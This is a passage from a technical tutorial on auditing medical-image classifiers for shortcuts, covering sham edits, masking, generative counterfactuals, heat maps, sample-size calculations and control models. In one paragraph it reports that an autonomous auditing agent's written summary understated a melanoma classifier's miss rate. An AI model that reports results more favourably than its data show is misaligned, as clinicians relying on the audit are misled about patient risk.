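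A sham edit guards against this mistake. The auditor has the program redraw the same patch without adding or removing a drain. In this example, the sham edit also raises the logit by 1.5, so none of the increase can be attributed to the drain.

Auditors can also correct for the side effects of editing by adding the feature to some images and erasing it from others. If a drain adds 2 to another model's logit and the blur from editing adds 1.5, drawing a drain raises the logit by 3.5 and erasing one lowers it by 0.5. Half the difference between these changes, (3.5 + 0.5) / 2, gives the drain's effect of 2, because the blur adds the same amount to both and cancels out. Both corrections assume that the side effect is equally large in every edit.

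### Real ink and simple edits

The most convincing way to alter an image is to change the subject before photographing it. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with violet ink, so a model can learn to treat the ink as a sign of melanoma. In *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a certified melanoma classifier on benign moles with and without ink. Its specificity was 84.1% without ink and 45.8% with it, so the ink raised the number of false alarms per 100 benign moles from about 16 to 54.

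Marking moles with real ink avoids traces of editing software, although two photographs of the same mole can still differ slightly in lighting or framing. The result applies to benign moles, and ink may matter in other ways when every lesion is malignant. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept marked images in its data because none of the lesions was benign. It also mentions a theoretical risk that doctors outline the more suspicious lesions, such as thick melanomas, in which case a model could use ink as a shortcut for thickness.

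Some edits follow a simple formula, so the auditor knows exactly what they do to each pixel. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built a program that chooses edits, such as changes in brightness, zoom or compression, to imitate the conditions of a planned use. For a prize-winning melanoma classifier intended for smartphone photographs, modest brightness changes lowered sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The program's written summary understated the problem. According to the summary, the classifier would miss every third melanoma under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means it would miss 53%, and it already missed 41% without the edit.

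Changing an image's brightness or sharpness can test whether a model relies on those properties, but it cannot remove a chest drain from the image. To test whether the model relies on an object, the auditor can copy or cover a patch of the image. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers of COVID-19 X-rays and, as a control, also swapped random patches of the same size.

### Masking the evidence of disease

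Masking usually covers the part of the image that a doctor would examine. If a model still detects the disease, it must be using something else. The auditor needs an outline of the relevant anatomy but doesn't need a list of suspected shortcuts.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied this to 93,203 frontal chest X-rays from the PadChest collection and five findings. They prepared five versions of the images:

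- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a whole box around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs, with everything else blacked out
- only the box, with everything else blacked out

They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version and tested them on all five. Networks trained and tested with the box blacked out still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60.

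Training on masked images shows that the area outside the lungs contains clues to the diagnosis, but not that a network trained on full images uses them. The researchers therefore also tested the full-image networks on the masked images. For all five findings, these networks did better on X-rays with the lungs masked out than on X-rays showing only the lungs.

Part of that difference may come from how unusual the masked images look. The team measured the cosine similarity between the representations of masked and full images, which averaged 0.90 for images without lungs and 0.76 for lungs alone. A network that normally relies on the lungs may still do badly on isolated lungs because it was not trained on such images.

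Covering the lungs also leaves some real evidence in view, such as an enlarged heart and some of the fluid that collects around the lungs. To find out how much of this a doctor could use, the team gave a radiology resident 75 images, three for each combination of finding and version. In the images without lungs, the resident found 2 of the 35 findings that were present, one of them an enlarged heart. The networks evidently used clues that the resident did not. But he also had difficulty with some full images, partly because nobody had told him the direction of the beam, which affects how large the heart looks.

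### The glaucoma model that looked clean

The same team tested networks that detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors examine the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the paler cup inside it. A cup that is large relative to the disc is a sign of glaucoma, but disc size alone is not.

Masking gave no sign of a shortcut. The networks had an AUC of 0.68 on full images and 0.78 on the disc alone. Blacking out the disc along its outline reduced the AUC to 0.58, and blacking out a whole box around the disc reduced it to 0.44, so the networks needed the disc.

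Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the mask for one class of images at a time, either the healthy eyes or those with glaucoma. In the version that shows only the disc, a larger mask makes the disc look bigger. The AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried and stayed there at every larger one. The networks had learned to respond to the size of the visible area. This could cause errors in practice, because average disc size varies between populations.

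The edit made disc size a perfect clue to the diagnosis, so any strong enough response to size would produce an AUC of 1.0, even if the networks also relied on other features. The enlarged mask also reveals a ring of tissue around the disc, which the networks may have used. The experiment shows that the networks respond to this edit, but not how much of the original AUC of 0.78 came from disc size.

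Masking the disc could not have revealed this, because the shortcut and the real evidence are in the same place. Masking has the same problem when a drain crosses a collapsed lung. Covering the lung also hides the drain, so the auditor has to change one and leave the other as it is.

### Adding disease with an image generator

Researchers increasingly make fine edits with generative models, which learn from real scans to produce new ones. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses one to add disease to healthy chest X-rays. It takes a real X-ray and a short text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass", and produces a version of the same chest with that finding.

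Two radiologists, one of them still in training, each checked 400 edited images without knowing the prompts. They judged 745 of the 800 images (93%) realistic. For six findings, the requested disease appeared in 89–99% of the images. Emphysema appeared in only 76% and lung nodules in only 70%, so the team dropped both from the audit.

The audit used seven images per patient, the original and one edit for each of the six findings. The researchers ran them through four published models that detect several diseases at once. If a model scores each disease by its own signs, adding a lung mass should raise the score for a mass and leave the other scores roughly unchanged. In all four models, other scores changed too. Even in Ark+, the model least affected overall, adding a mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

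RoentMod's mistakes explain some of this. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs (edema), and in 35–50% of those meant to show each of the other conditions. A model that gives such an image a higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore be right. Edema and an enlarged heart often occur together in patients, and the generator probably learned this correlation from the hospital images it was trained on. An auditor who used RoentMod's edema images to test whether a model confuses the two conditions would be using images that mostly show both.

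The evidence is better for unexpected pairs, such as a higher hernia score after RoentMod adds edema. That increase is hard to justify medically, and the radiologists rarely saw findings outside the eight on their list. But Cooke and colleagues concede that the edits may contain changes no radiologist can see. The radiologists also saw no unedited X-rays in the study, so nobody knows how many real images they would have called unrealistic.

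### A shortcut of known strength

A single audit can't show whether its edits measure the intended shortcut. A more informative test gives the same edits to several models that depend on the shortcut to different degrees. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, did this with the direction of the X-ray beam. Their generator, RadCF, edits an image in three steps:

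1. It converts the X-ray into a pattern of noise, taking account of the patient's age and sex, the beam direction and whether there is fluid around the lungs. Ideally, the noise then contains only what those four attributes leave out, such as the individual anatomy.
2. The user changes one attribute.
3. The generator turns the same noise back into an image with the new attribute.

The researchers selected training images from the NIH collection at ten levels of bias. At the lowest level, 9.9% of X-rays with the beam from the front and 17.9% of those with the beam from behind showed fluid. At the highest, the figures were 0.6% and 81.0%. They trained networks on each selection to detect fluid, then used RadCF to reverse the beam direction in every test image.

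Reversing the direction changed the yes-or-no answer for 11% of images at the lowest bias level and 47% at the highest. The rank correlation between bias and change rate was 0.94. As a control, the team mirrored the original images, shifted them slightly and varied their brightness and colours. These random edits changed answers at about the same rate across the ten bias levels, so the more biased networks were not simply more sensitive to any edit.

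The exact rates are less certain than the trend. In a second experiment from the same study, ordinary training gave change rates of 7% at the lowest bias level and 59% at the highest, where the standard deviation was 20 percentage points. Even the lowest level has some bias, since fluid is still nearly twice as common in one direction as in the other.

Xing and colleagues conclude that measuring accuracy on real images would not have revealed the shortcut, because the AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. But the AUC did fall as the bias grew. On images with the same mix as the most biased training set, a classifier that used only the beam direction would have an AUC of about 0.96. The real test images probably had a weaker correlation between beam direction and label, in which case the falling AUC was itself a warning.

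The random edits are also not true sham edits, because they never passed through the generator. RadCF could have produced sham edits by converting an X-ray to noise and back with every attribute unchanged. The team used this procedure to check image quality but not as the control in the audit.

The missing control seems to matter. After RadCF reversed the beam direction, a separate classifier agreed with the original label for fluid in only 72.6% of images. Some of the disagreements must be the classifier's own errors, because agreement was only 82.7% even when RadCF edited age. At the lowest bias, the fluid detectors had an AUC of 0.841 on real images and 0.748 on edited ones. The edits therefore seem to remove, add or obscure some evidence of fluid, so some of the changed answers may be correct.

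A side effect that influenced all the networks equally would not explain the trend, because it would raise the change rate at every level of bias, whereas the measured rate rose with the bias. An auditor with one closed product has only one rate and cannot separate the effect of bias from the side effect without a sham edit.

### Letting the generator find the concept

In those experiments, researchers chose a concept and measured the model's response. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) started from the response instead. They used a generative model to alter skin images so that a classifier's output moved towards "benign" or "malignant", and dermatologists then described what had changed.

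Across five dermatology classifiers, the changes affected signs that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but also undesirable features, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. This approach can reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. But a generator may change several things at once, so the auditor must still edit each suspected concept separately to find out which ones changed the score.

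### Checking the edits

An auditor choosing a generator has to weigh two kinds of error: failing to change the intended concept and changing something else. Xing and colleagues compared several editing methods by using each to add or remove fluid in 1,000 NIH images, then evaluated the results with separate classifiers.

| Editing method | Fluid changed as intended | Beam direction kept | Sex kept | Average age error |
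|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, guided by text alone | 77.6% | 74.8% | 68.0% | 15.0 years |
| RadEdit, confined to a marked area | 56.6% | 99.5% | 97.2% | 7.0 years |
| RadEdit, adapted to take attributes directly | 68.2% | 100% | 97.6% | 5.3 years |

SDXL changed the fluid most often but also did the most damage to the rest of the image. About a third of the edited patients no longer appeared to be the same sex, so a change in the audited model's output after an SDXL edit would be poor evidence that the model relies on fluid. Confining the edit to a marked area protects the rest of the image but makes the intended change fail more often.

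Failed edits make a model look less reliant on the edited feature than it is. RadCF can add or remove medical devices, which is close to what is needed to test whether a model relies on drains. A classifier detected the intended change in 72.9% of cases. If exactly that share of device removals succeeded, a model that changed its answer every time a device truly disappeared, and never otherwise, would show a change rate of 73% instead of 100%. Auditors should therefore report the edit success rate with their results, and preferably analyze the successful edits separately.

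Even the success rate depends on which classifier measures it. When the same researchers ran six classifiers on one set of RadCF edits, the share of images in which fluid had apparently changed ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. Radiologists should check at least a sample. They need to see real images, as a baseline, mixed in random order with sham-edited and fully edited ones, and to record whether the drain changed, whether the collapse changed and whether anything else looks different.

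Expert review can show only that edited images look realistic to people. Networks can identify the hospital an image came from by traces that no radiologist would notice, and they may detect a generator's edits in the same way. The auditor can test for such traces by training a small network to tell sham-edited images from untouched ones. If it succeeds, the generator leaves a trace, and comparing the audited model's outputs on the two sets of images shows whether that model responds to it.

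Correlations that a generator inherits from its training data are harder to remove. If its training images show drains mostly beside collapsed lungs, it may add a faint collapse when it draws a drain. A sham edit won't reveal this because the collapse appears only with the drain. Copying a real drain from another X-ray into the image avoids this problem but leaves visible joins. If both kinds of edit change the audited model's output by similar amounts, neither the joins nor the generator's learned correlations are likely to explain the change.

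If a developer trains a model on images from the same generator that the auditor uses, the model could pass the audit by learning that generator's quirks. To avoid this, Xing and colleagues used one version of RadCF to produce extra training images and another to audit the resulting model. With the extra images, the change rate at the highest bias fell from 59% to 12%.

### Heat maps as a cheaper guide

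Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced a model's output. They require no edited images, so auditors often use them to look for shortcuts. Most methods for making them need access to the network's internals. Others cover small areas of the image in turn and record how the score changes, which works on a closed product but takes many runs. Sourget and colleagues used 1,000 runs per image.

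An auditor who looks through heat maps one at a time is likely to pick out whatever seems suspicious. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with OSCAR, a statistical test over a whole dataset. OSCAR uses the same three networks and subtracts rankings in the same way as the later method that traced signs of sex to the breast shadow, but it takes the median rank of each region over all images. This gives one ranking per network and a single correlation for the whole dataset. A high correlation means that the audited network and the sex network emphasise the same regions, beyond what the diagnosis explains.

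The researchers tested OSCAR on CheXpert chest X-rays with an extreme shortcut. In 9,950 of 10,000 training images, the patient was either a woman with fluid around the lungs or a man without it. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. On brain MRI scans with a similar link between sex and Alzheimer's disease, it was 0.89. As they weakened the link in the chest X-rays, the correlation fell towards zero.

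A linear probe would not have revealed the difference. For the first network design, it predicted sex with an AUC of 0.924 from the biased network and 0.909 from the balanced one. OSCAR came much closer to measuring reliance, but it only measures whether two networks emphasise the same places, which can be misleading. The glaucoma networks' heat maps highlighted the optic disc, where the real evidence lies, but could not show that the networks responded to its size.

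Achara and colleagues also tried to repair the biased networks by weakening the regions OSCAR had identified. On photographs of faces, this raised one network's accuracy for the worst-affected group from 21% to 75%. On the chest X-rays, the highlighted regions were a poor guide to what needed changing, and accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for one design and fell from 35% to 33% for the other. They suggest this is because the signs of sex are spread across the chest and fluid has no fixed position.

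OSCAR needs attribute labels, two extra networks, and images in which the same anatomy is always in roughly the same place. Meeting these requirements takes a lot of work, even though the method is meant to save effort. OSCAR makes sense mainly for attributes such as sex, which no simple edit can change.

### Heat maps and individual errors

Hospitals often show a heat map beside each result and expect the reader to notice when the model has used the wrong part of the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heat maps can warn readers in this way. They trained two networks of different designs on NIH X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions by each on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

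For each decision, they calculated enrichment, which is the share of the heat map's total inside the chest divided by the chest's share of the image. If 80% of the heat lies in a chest that fills half the image, enrichment is 1.6. They then calculated an AUC for how well enrichment separates correct positive findings from false alarms. For comparison, they used the distance between the model's logit and its threshold, a simple measure of confidence.

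| DenseNet-121, positive findings | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding enrichment to a confidence-based warning system calibrated at the NIH barely changed its performance, and the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi, it made the DenseNet-121 system worse by 0.023. Findings with more concentrated heat maps had been wrong slightly more often at the NIH, so the system treated them as less reliable, but in Hanoi they were right more often. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the mix of findings at each hospital, because enrichment performed close to chance within most individual findings.

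DenseNet-121 ends in the same pooling and linear head that can spoil a TCAV score. Its full heat map consists of the weighted values before pooling, so the map's average equals the logit minus a constant. A confident false alarm therefore comes with a strong heat map, usually in the chest, because the misleading evidence is there.

Enrichment is also coarse. It measures only whether the model used the chest, so a pneumothorax model that recognised only chest drains, which are inside the chest, could have excellent enrichment on every image. A more precise heat map might highlight the drain and give the auditor a good reason to erase it, but the evidence that the model relied on the drain would come from the change in score afterwards.

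## How many images are needed and how to sample them

A large test set can contain almost no images of the combination an audit depends on, such as a particular finding on a particular scanner. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) set aside for testing a fifth of 108,076 PadChest chest X-rays taken on two makes of scanner. The split kept the share of pneumothorax images equal in the training and test sets, but not for each make separately. Only three of the 10,931 test images from one make showed a pneumothorax. With three positive images, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUC by 0.33. A better split would not have helped much, because the whole collection has only 39 pneumothorax images from that make. The mammography comparison that relied on 14 cancers from an older machine had the same weakness.

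### The drain calculation

Suppose a pneumothorax model detects 90% of collapsed lungs with chest drains, and an auditor wants to find out whether its sensitivity falls to 75% without them. The auditor has to choose a significance level, which is the accepted risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a gap that does. Common choices are 5% and 80%. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula. With *n* diseased images in each group and true sensitivities s₁ and s₂, it works as follows:

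1. A sensitivity measured on *n* images varies by chance, with a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n).
2. The difference between the two measured sensitivities has a standard error of √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)]/n).
3. At the 5% level, the auditor reports a gap if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total.
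4. Setting s₁ − s₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

In the drain example, n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 = 96.8, so the auditor needs 97 images of collapsed lungs with drains and 97 without.

If 5% of a hospital's X-rays show a collapsed lung and a fifth of those have no drain, 1% show a collapsed lung without a drain. A random sample of about 97 / 0.01 = 9,700 images would contain 97 of these on average. For a 95% chance of getting at least 97, the auditor needs about 11,500 images.

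| Sensitivity without a drain (0.90 with one) | Diseased images per group | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 29 | 2,900 |
| 0.75 | 97 | 9,700 |
| 0.80 | 197 | 19,700 |
| 0.85 | 683 | 68,300 |

A random sample also contains four times as many collapsed lungs with drains as without. If the auditor uses all of these images, 74 without drains are enough to detect the fall to 0.75, which reduces the random sample to about 7,400 images. An auditor who can choose the group sizes should take more images from the group whose results vary more. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives 77 images with drains and 111 without, only six fewer in total than with equal groups.

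The formula gives the number of images needed to detect any gap. Singh and colleagues also allow for a tolerated gap, which the auditor subtracts from the expected gap before squaring. To show that the gap exceeds 5 percentage points, the auditor would need 218 images per group instead of 97.

Homeyer and colleagues point out that developers want a precise estimate more often than a yes-or-no test, and advise choosing a sample size that gives the desired confidence interval width. With 97 images per group, a measured gap of 15 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25 points, which is good evidence that a gap exists but leaves its size uncertain.

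### When the model makes no mistakes

Small groups can also give false reassurance. If a model misses a share *p* of some kind of image, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent images of that kind is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of a perfect result is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A model that detects all 30 drain-free collapses in a set could therefore still miss up to 9.5% of such cases. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 images with no misses. The same rule applies to edited images. If erasing the drain from 30 X-rays never changes the model's answer, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 9.5%.

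### Several images of one patient

These calculations assume that each image provides independent evidence. Hospitals often X-ray a patient with a drain repeatedly to check the tube, and a model that misses the collapse on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday. If each patient contributes *m* images and the model's errors on two images of the same patient have a correlation of ρ, the useful sample size shrinks by a factor called the design effect:

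design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 images from 25 patients and a correlation of 0.6 between images of the same patient, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, so the 100 images are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. CheXpert averages 3.4 images per patient, so the effect could be large there.

The simplest remedy is to use one image per patient. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) did this with MIMIC-CXR in their paper on *meval*, a statistical toolbox for comparing subgroups in medical imaging. They kept each patient's image with the most disease labels to reduce label errors, but this favours images with several findings. Picking each patient's image at random avoids that bias. An auditor who wants to keep every image can calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole patients instead of single images.

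### Testing many subgroups

An audit usually involves several comparisons. If a model has no gaps and an auditor tests 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. In the drain calculation, this raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.02 and the requirement from 97 to 185 images per group.

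Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni method, which gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. To limit the number of tests, they compare each subgroup only with the one that differs from it on every attribute, such as women under 25 with men of 25 and over. This detects gaps efficiently but doesn't show whether sex or age is responsible. They also warn against choosing which subgroups to test after looking at the results.

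Even a large dataset can have too few patients in each subgroup when attributes are combined. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care from patient records rather than images. In the test set of 50,650 patients, three quarters of the subgroups defined by one attribute were large enough for adequate power, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. A ranking of the subgroups on these patients also had almost no correlation (0.03) with the gaps between the models on a separate set. An auditor should therefore confirm the worst-looking subgroup on new images before reporting it.

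The formulas become unreliable in small groups. In Adu Bonsu's simulations with 25 patients and no true gap, the procedure reported a gap 61% of the time, about twice the rate its approximation predicted. The simulated and predicted rates were closer with about 200 patients or more.

Subgroups found by a program need the same precautions. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified version of Domino to sort chest X-rays into 15 groups, then tested a model that detects an enlarged heart. The groups were formed on one set of images and performance was measured on another, with a Bonferroni correction. In seven groups, sensitivity differed significantly from that of the remaining images. However, the sorting used the model's scores. One group consisted mostly of images with high scores and had a sensitivity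 of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. Any group selected for high scores will show that pattern, even after correction for multiple tests.

Another group contained many pacemakers, so Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that group. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 of the 22,281 test images were labeled for pacemakers. Even if all 200 showed a pacemaker and half showed an enlarged heart, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 points. The improvement could easily be noise, although comparing both models on the same images may make it somewhat more certain.

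### Random, stratified, enriched and matched samples

In a random sample, every image in the archive has the same chance of selection, so rare combinations stay rare.

For a stratified sample, the auditor divides the archive by a recorded property, such as scanner or diagnosis, then samples at random within each part. Keeping the parts in their original proportions prevents any one from being over-represented by chance. Proportional sampling doesn't supply more rare cases, and it controls only the properties used to divide the archive. For example, PadChest's three pneumothoraces from one scanner ended up in a test set stratified by diagnosis alone.

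An enriched sample takes extra images from rare subgroups. For their MIMIC-CXR test set, Sutariya and Petersen drew 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, or all available images where there were fewer. This took only 1,757 images because one image can count towards several labels. Enrichment ensures that most groups are represented, but comparisons between them can still lack statistical power. With 35 positive images per group, sensitivity has to fall from 0.90 to about 0.63 before an audit has an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

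Enrichment saves labelling only if the auditor can find the rare images easily. Suppose a program searches the reports of 100,000 X-rays and marks 1,500 as drain-free collapses, 600 of them correctly. A radiologist could find 97 real cases by checking only about 243 of the marked images. But the archive contains 1,000 drain-free collapses, and the program missed the other 400, perhaps because the reporting radiologist missed them too. If the audited model detects 90% of the marked cases and 50% of the others, its true sensitivity is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%. An auditor who searched only the marked images would measure 90%. Sampling some unmarked images too would correct this, but only about four in every thousand would be drain-free collapses.

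For a matched sample, the auditor pairs each collapsed lung without a drain with one that has a drain and is similar in, for example, collapse size, patient age and scanner. Matching makes the comparison fairer and can also reduce the number of images needed. If the model's successes and failures have a correlation of 0.3 within pairs, 70 pairs provide the same power as two independent groups of 97. The reduction is smaller if the auditor has to drop many cases that lack a good match.

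### Recovering clinical performance from an enriched set

To recover clinical averages from an enriched set, the auditor weights each image by its combination's share in the clinic divided by that combination's share in the set. The table assumes the same hospital, with drains in 5% of healthy lungs, and an audit set of 100 images per combination.

| Combination | Share in clinic | Share in set | Weight | Flagged by the model |
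|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 4% | 25% | 0.16 | 90 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 1% | 25% | 0.04 | 75 |
| Healthy lung, drain | 4.75% | 25% | 0.19 | 20 |
| Healthy lung, no drain | 90.25% | 25% | 3.61 | 4 |

Without weights, sensitivity is 82.5%, specificity is 88% and 87% of flags are correct. With weights, the collapsed lungs contribute 90 × 0.16 + 75 × 0.04 = 17.4 correct flags out of a weighted total of 20, so sensitivity is 87%. The healthy lungs contribute 20 × 0.19 + 4 × 3.61 = 18.2 false alarms out of a weighted total of 380, so specificity is 95.2%. At this hospital, only 17.4 / (17.4 + 18.2) = 49% of flags would be correct.

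That last figure is very uncertain because it depends mainly on the four false alarms among healthy lungs without drains. The 95% interval for four out of 100 is 1.6% to 9.8%, which alone means the share of correct flags could be anywhere from about 31% to 65%. An auditor who wants both a comparison and an average should add more images of the most common combination, which are the easiest to find.

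Weighting cannot make up for a combination that is missing from the set. If the set had no collapsed lungs without drains, the model could detect anywhere from none to all of them, so its sensitivity at this hospital could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. In an emergency department where only 20% of collapsed lungs have drains, the range would be 18% to 98%, which is too wide to be useful. The auditor can report such a range, but any single figure would depend on a guess about the untested images. Weights also cannot correct for atypical images within a combination.

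### Choosing which images to label next

Running a model on a whole archive costs little compared with paying radiologists to label the images. Active testing is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing the most informative images one at a time. Choosing the images about which the model is least certain will make the measured error rate too high, because these images tend to be harder than average.

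Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, draw each image at random instead, with higher probabilities for images on which they expect larger errors. A second model, called a surrogate, supplies those expectations. They then correct for the unequal probabilities. With *N* images in the archive and *M* to label, the *m*-th image chosen has the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

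Here *q* is the probability of choosing that image at that step. If all remaining images are equally likely to be chosen, the weight is 1. Suppose the archive has 1,000 images and the auditor can label 100. The first image chosen has a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely as average to be chosen, and 1.90 if it was half as likely. The weighted average of the errors is unbiased as long as every remaining image has some chance of being chosen at each step. Mixing in a small amount of uniform random sampling guarantees this.

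Active testing can be less accurate than random sampling when it relies on poor predictions of the model's errors. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with one of their own on two collections of everyday photographs, using 500 labels for each collection. Random sampling estimated the model's average loss more accurately than standard active testing, probably because the surrogate was poor at predicting which images the model would get wrong. Their method also uses labels guessed by another model. It calculates the loss implied by the guesses for every image and uses these values to remove predictable variation from the measured losses, without treating the guesses as correct. This method usually did better than random sampling, and its confidence intervals had the intended coverage.

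Neither study tested medical images. In an audit for shortcuts, the surrogate may rely on drains too, and would then confidently classify a collapsed lung without a drain as healthy, just as the audited model does. The program would rarely select the images that matter most, and the few it did select would have very large weights. Using a surrogate trained on different data, or sampling separately within each combination of drain status and suspected collapse, would reduce this risk.

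Most active testing also aims to estimate average performance rather than a gap between groups. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) targets such gaps in hate-speech detection, and in one setting its active method reached a given accuracy with about 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling. But it was designed to save queries to a language model, and model queries aren't the main cost in imaging. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) notes that reliable estimates for several groups need information from each of them. Its measure gives little weight to disparities among very rare groups, so it is poorly suited to finding failures on a rare combination. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) combines active testing with stratified sampling, so it seems the more natural starting point for an audit with known combinations.

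### Diversity scores

Checking a set with a general diversity score might seem easier than counting combinations. The Vendi Score, for example, compares every pair of images and estimates the effective number of different kinds of image in the set. Sourget and colleagues tested several such scores on PadChest, but for choosing training sets, not audit sets. They trained pneumothorax models on the full training data and on four subsets, each limited to one sex or one scanner, and checked whether more diverse training sets gave higher AUCs.

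Most scores based on images or patient records predicted model performance poorly, with rank correlations of 0.4 or less. The images from the Philips scanner had the highest Vendi Score based on features from a standard network, but training on them gave an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.80 for the full data. A score based on the meaning of the radiologists' reports had a correlation of 0.8, but with only five training sets, a random ordering would do at least as well about 7% of the time.

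The radiology resident the team interviewed considered the scanner the main source of diversity. In the training data, however, pneumothorax was about eight times as common in images from the Philips scanner as in images from the other scanner. Including both scanners therefore added variety but also introduced a possible shortcut.

Diversity scores have a more basic limitation for audits, because they ignore which concept occurs with which diagnosis. One of the earlier test sets had drains in 80% of collapsed lungs and 5% of healthy ones, and the other had the reverse. A Vendi Score that treated the four combinations of drain and diagnosis as completely different kinds of image, and ignored all other variation, would be 2.84 for both sets. Yet the drain detector does well on the first set and far worse than chance on the second.

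## Testing the audit set on models with known shortcuts

If an audit finds no sign that a product relies on chest drains, the product may ignore them, or the audit may have missed the reliance because the set had too few collapsed lungs without drains, the edits failed or the statistical test was too weak. An auditor can check whether the audit is able to detect such reliance by running it on control models, networks trained so that the auditor knows what they have learned.

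A positive control is a model that has learned the shortcut, and a negative control is one that has not. The audit detection rate is the share of positive controls that the audit flags, and the audit false-alarm rate is the share of negative controls that it flags.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that before testing, an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a product relies on drains. The table shows how the audit should change that estimate.

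| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of reliance after a clean result | Chance of reliance after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 2% | 89% |
| 40% | 5% | 21% | 77% |
| 95% | 50% | 4% | 45% |

With a detection rate of 40%, a clean result only lowers the estimate from 30% to 21%. An auditor who hasn't measured the two rates doesn't know which row applies, so can't say how reassuring the result is.

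### The procedure

For chest drains, the test could go like this:

1. Take a collection with reliable drain labels and build several training sets. For the negative controls, make drains equally common among collapsed and healthy lungs. For the positive controls, vary the strength of the shortcut, for example by putting drains in 60%, 75% or 95% of the collapsed lungs and in 40%, 25% or 5% of the healthy ones.
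2. Train several networks on each set, using different designs and random starting points.
3. Check what each network learned, with images and a method that play no part in the audit. A network trained on biased images may still ignore the drain.
4. Write down the rule for flagging a model. If the rule needs tuning, tune it on some of the control models and keep the rest for the final count.
5. Run the whole audit on the remaining controls, including any steps that people carry out, without telling those people which models have the shortcut.
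6. Count the flags separately for each strength.

With 20 controls at each level, the audit might flag 19 of the strongest positive controls, 12 of the middle ones, 4 of the weakest and 1 negative control. The overall detection rate of 58% would mean little, because it depends on how many controls of each strength the auditor trained. The rates of 95%, 60% and 20% show that a clean result is good evidence against strong reliance on a shortcut but almost none against weak reliance.

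Having few controls leaves a lot of uncertainty. Even if the audit flagged none of 20 negative controls, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

### Planted signals in hand and knee X-rays

Common explanation methods did poorly in an early test of this kind. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a signal in one class of the training images: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on the images of children who had not reached puberty.

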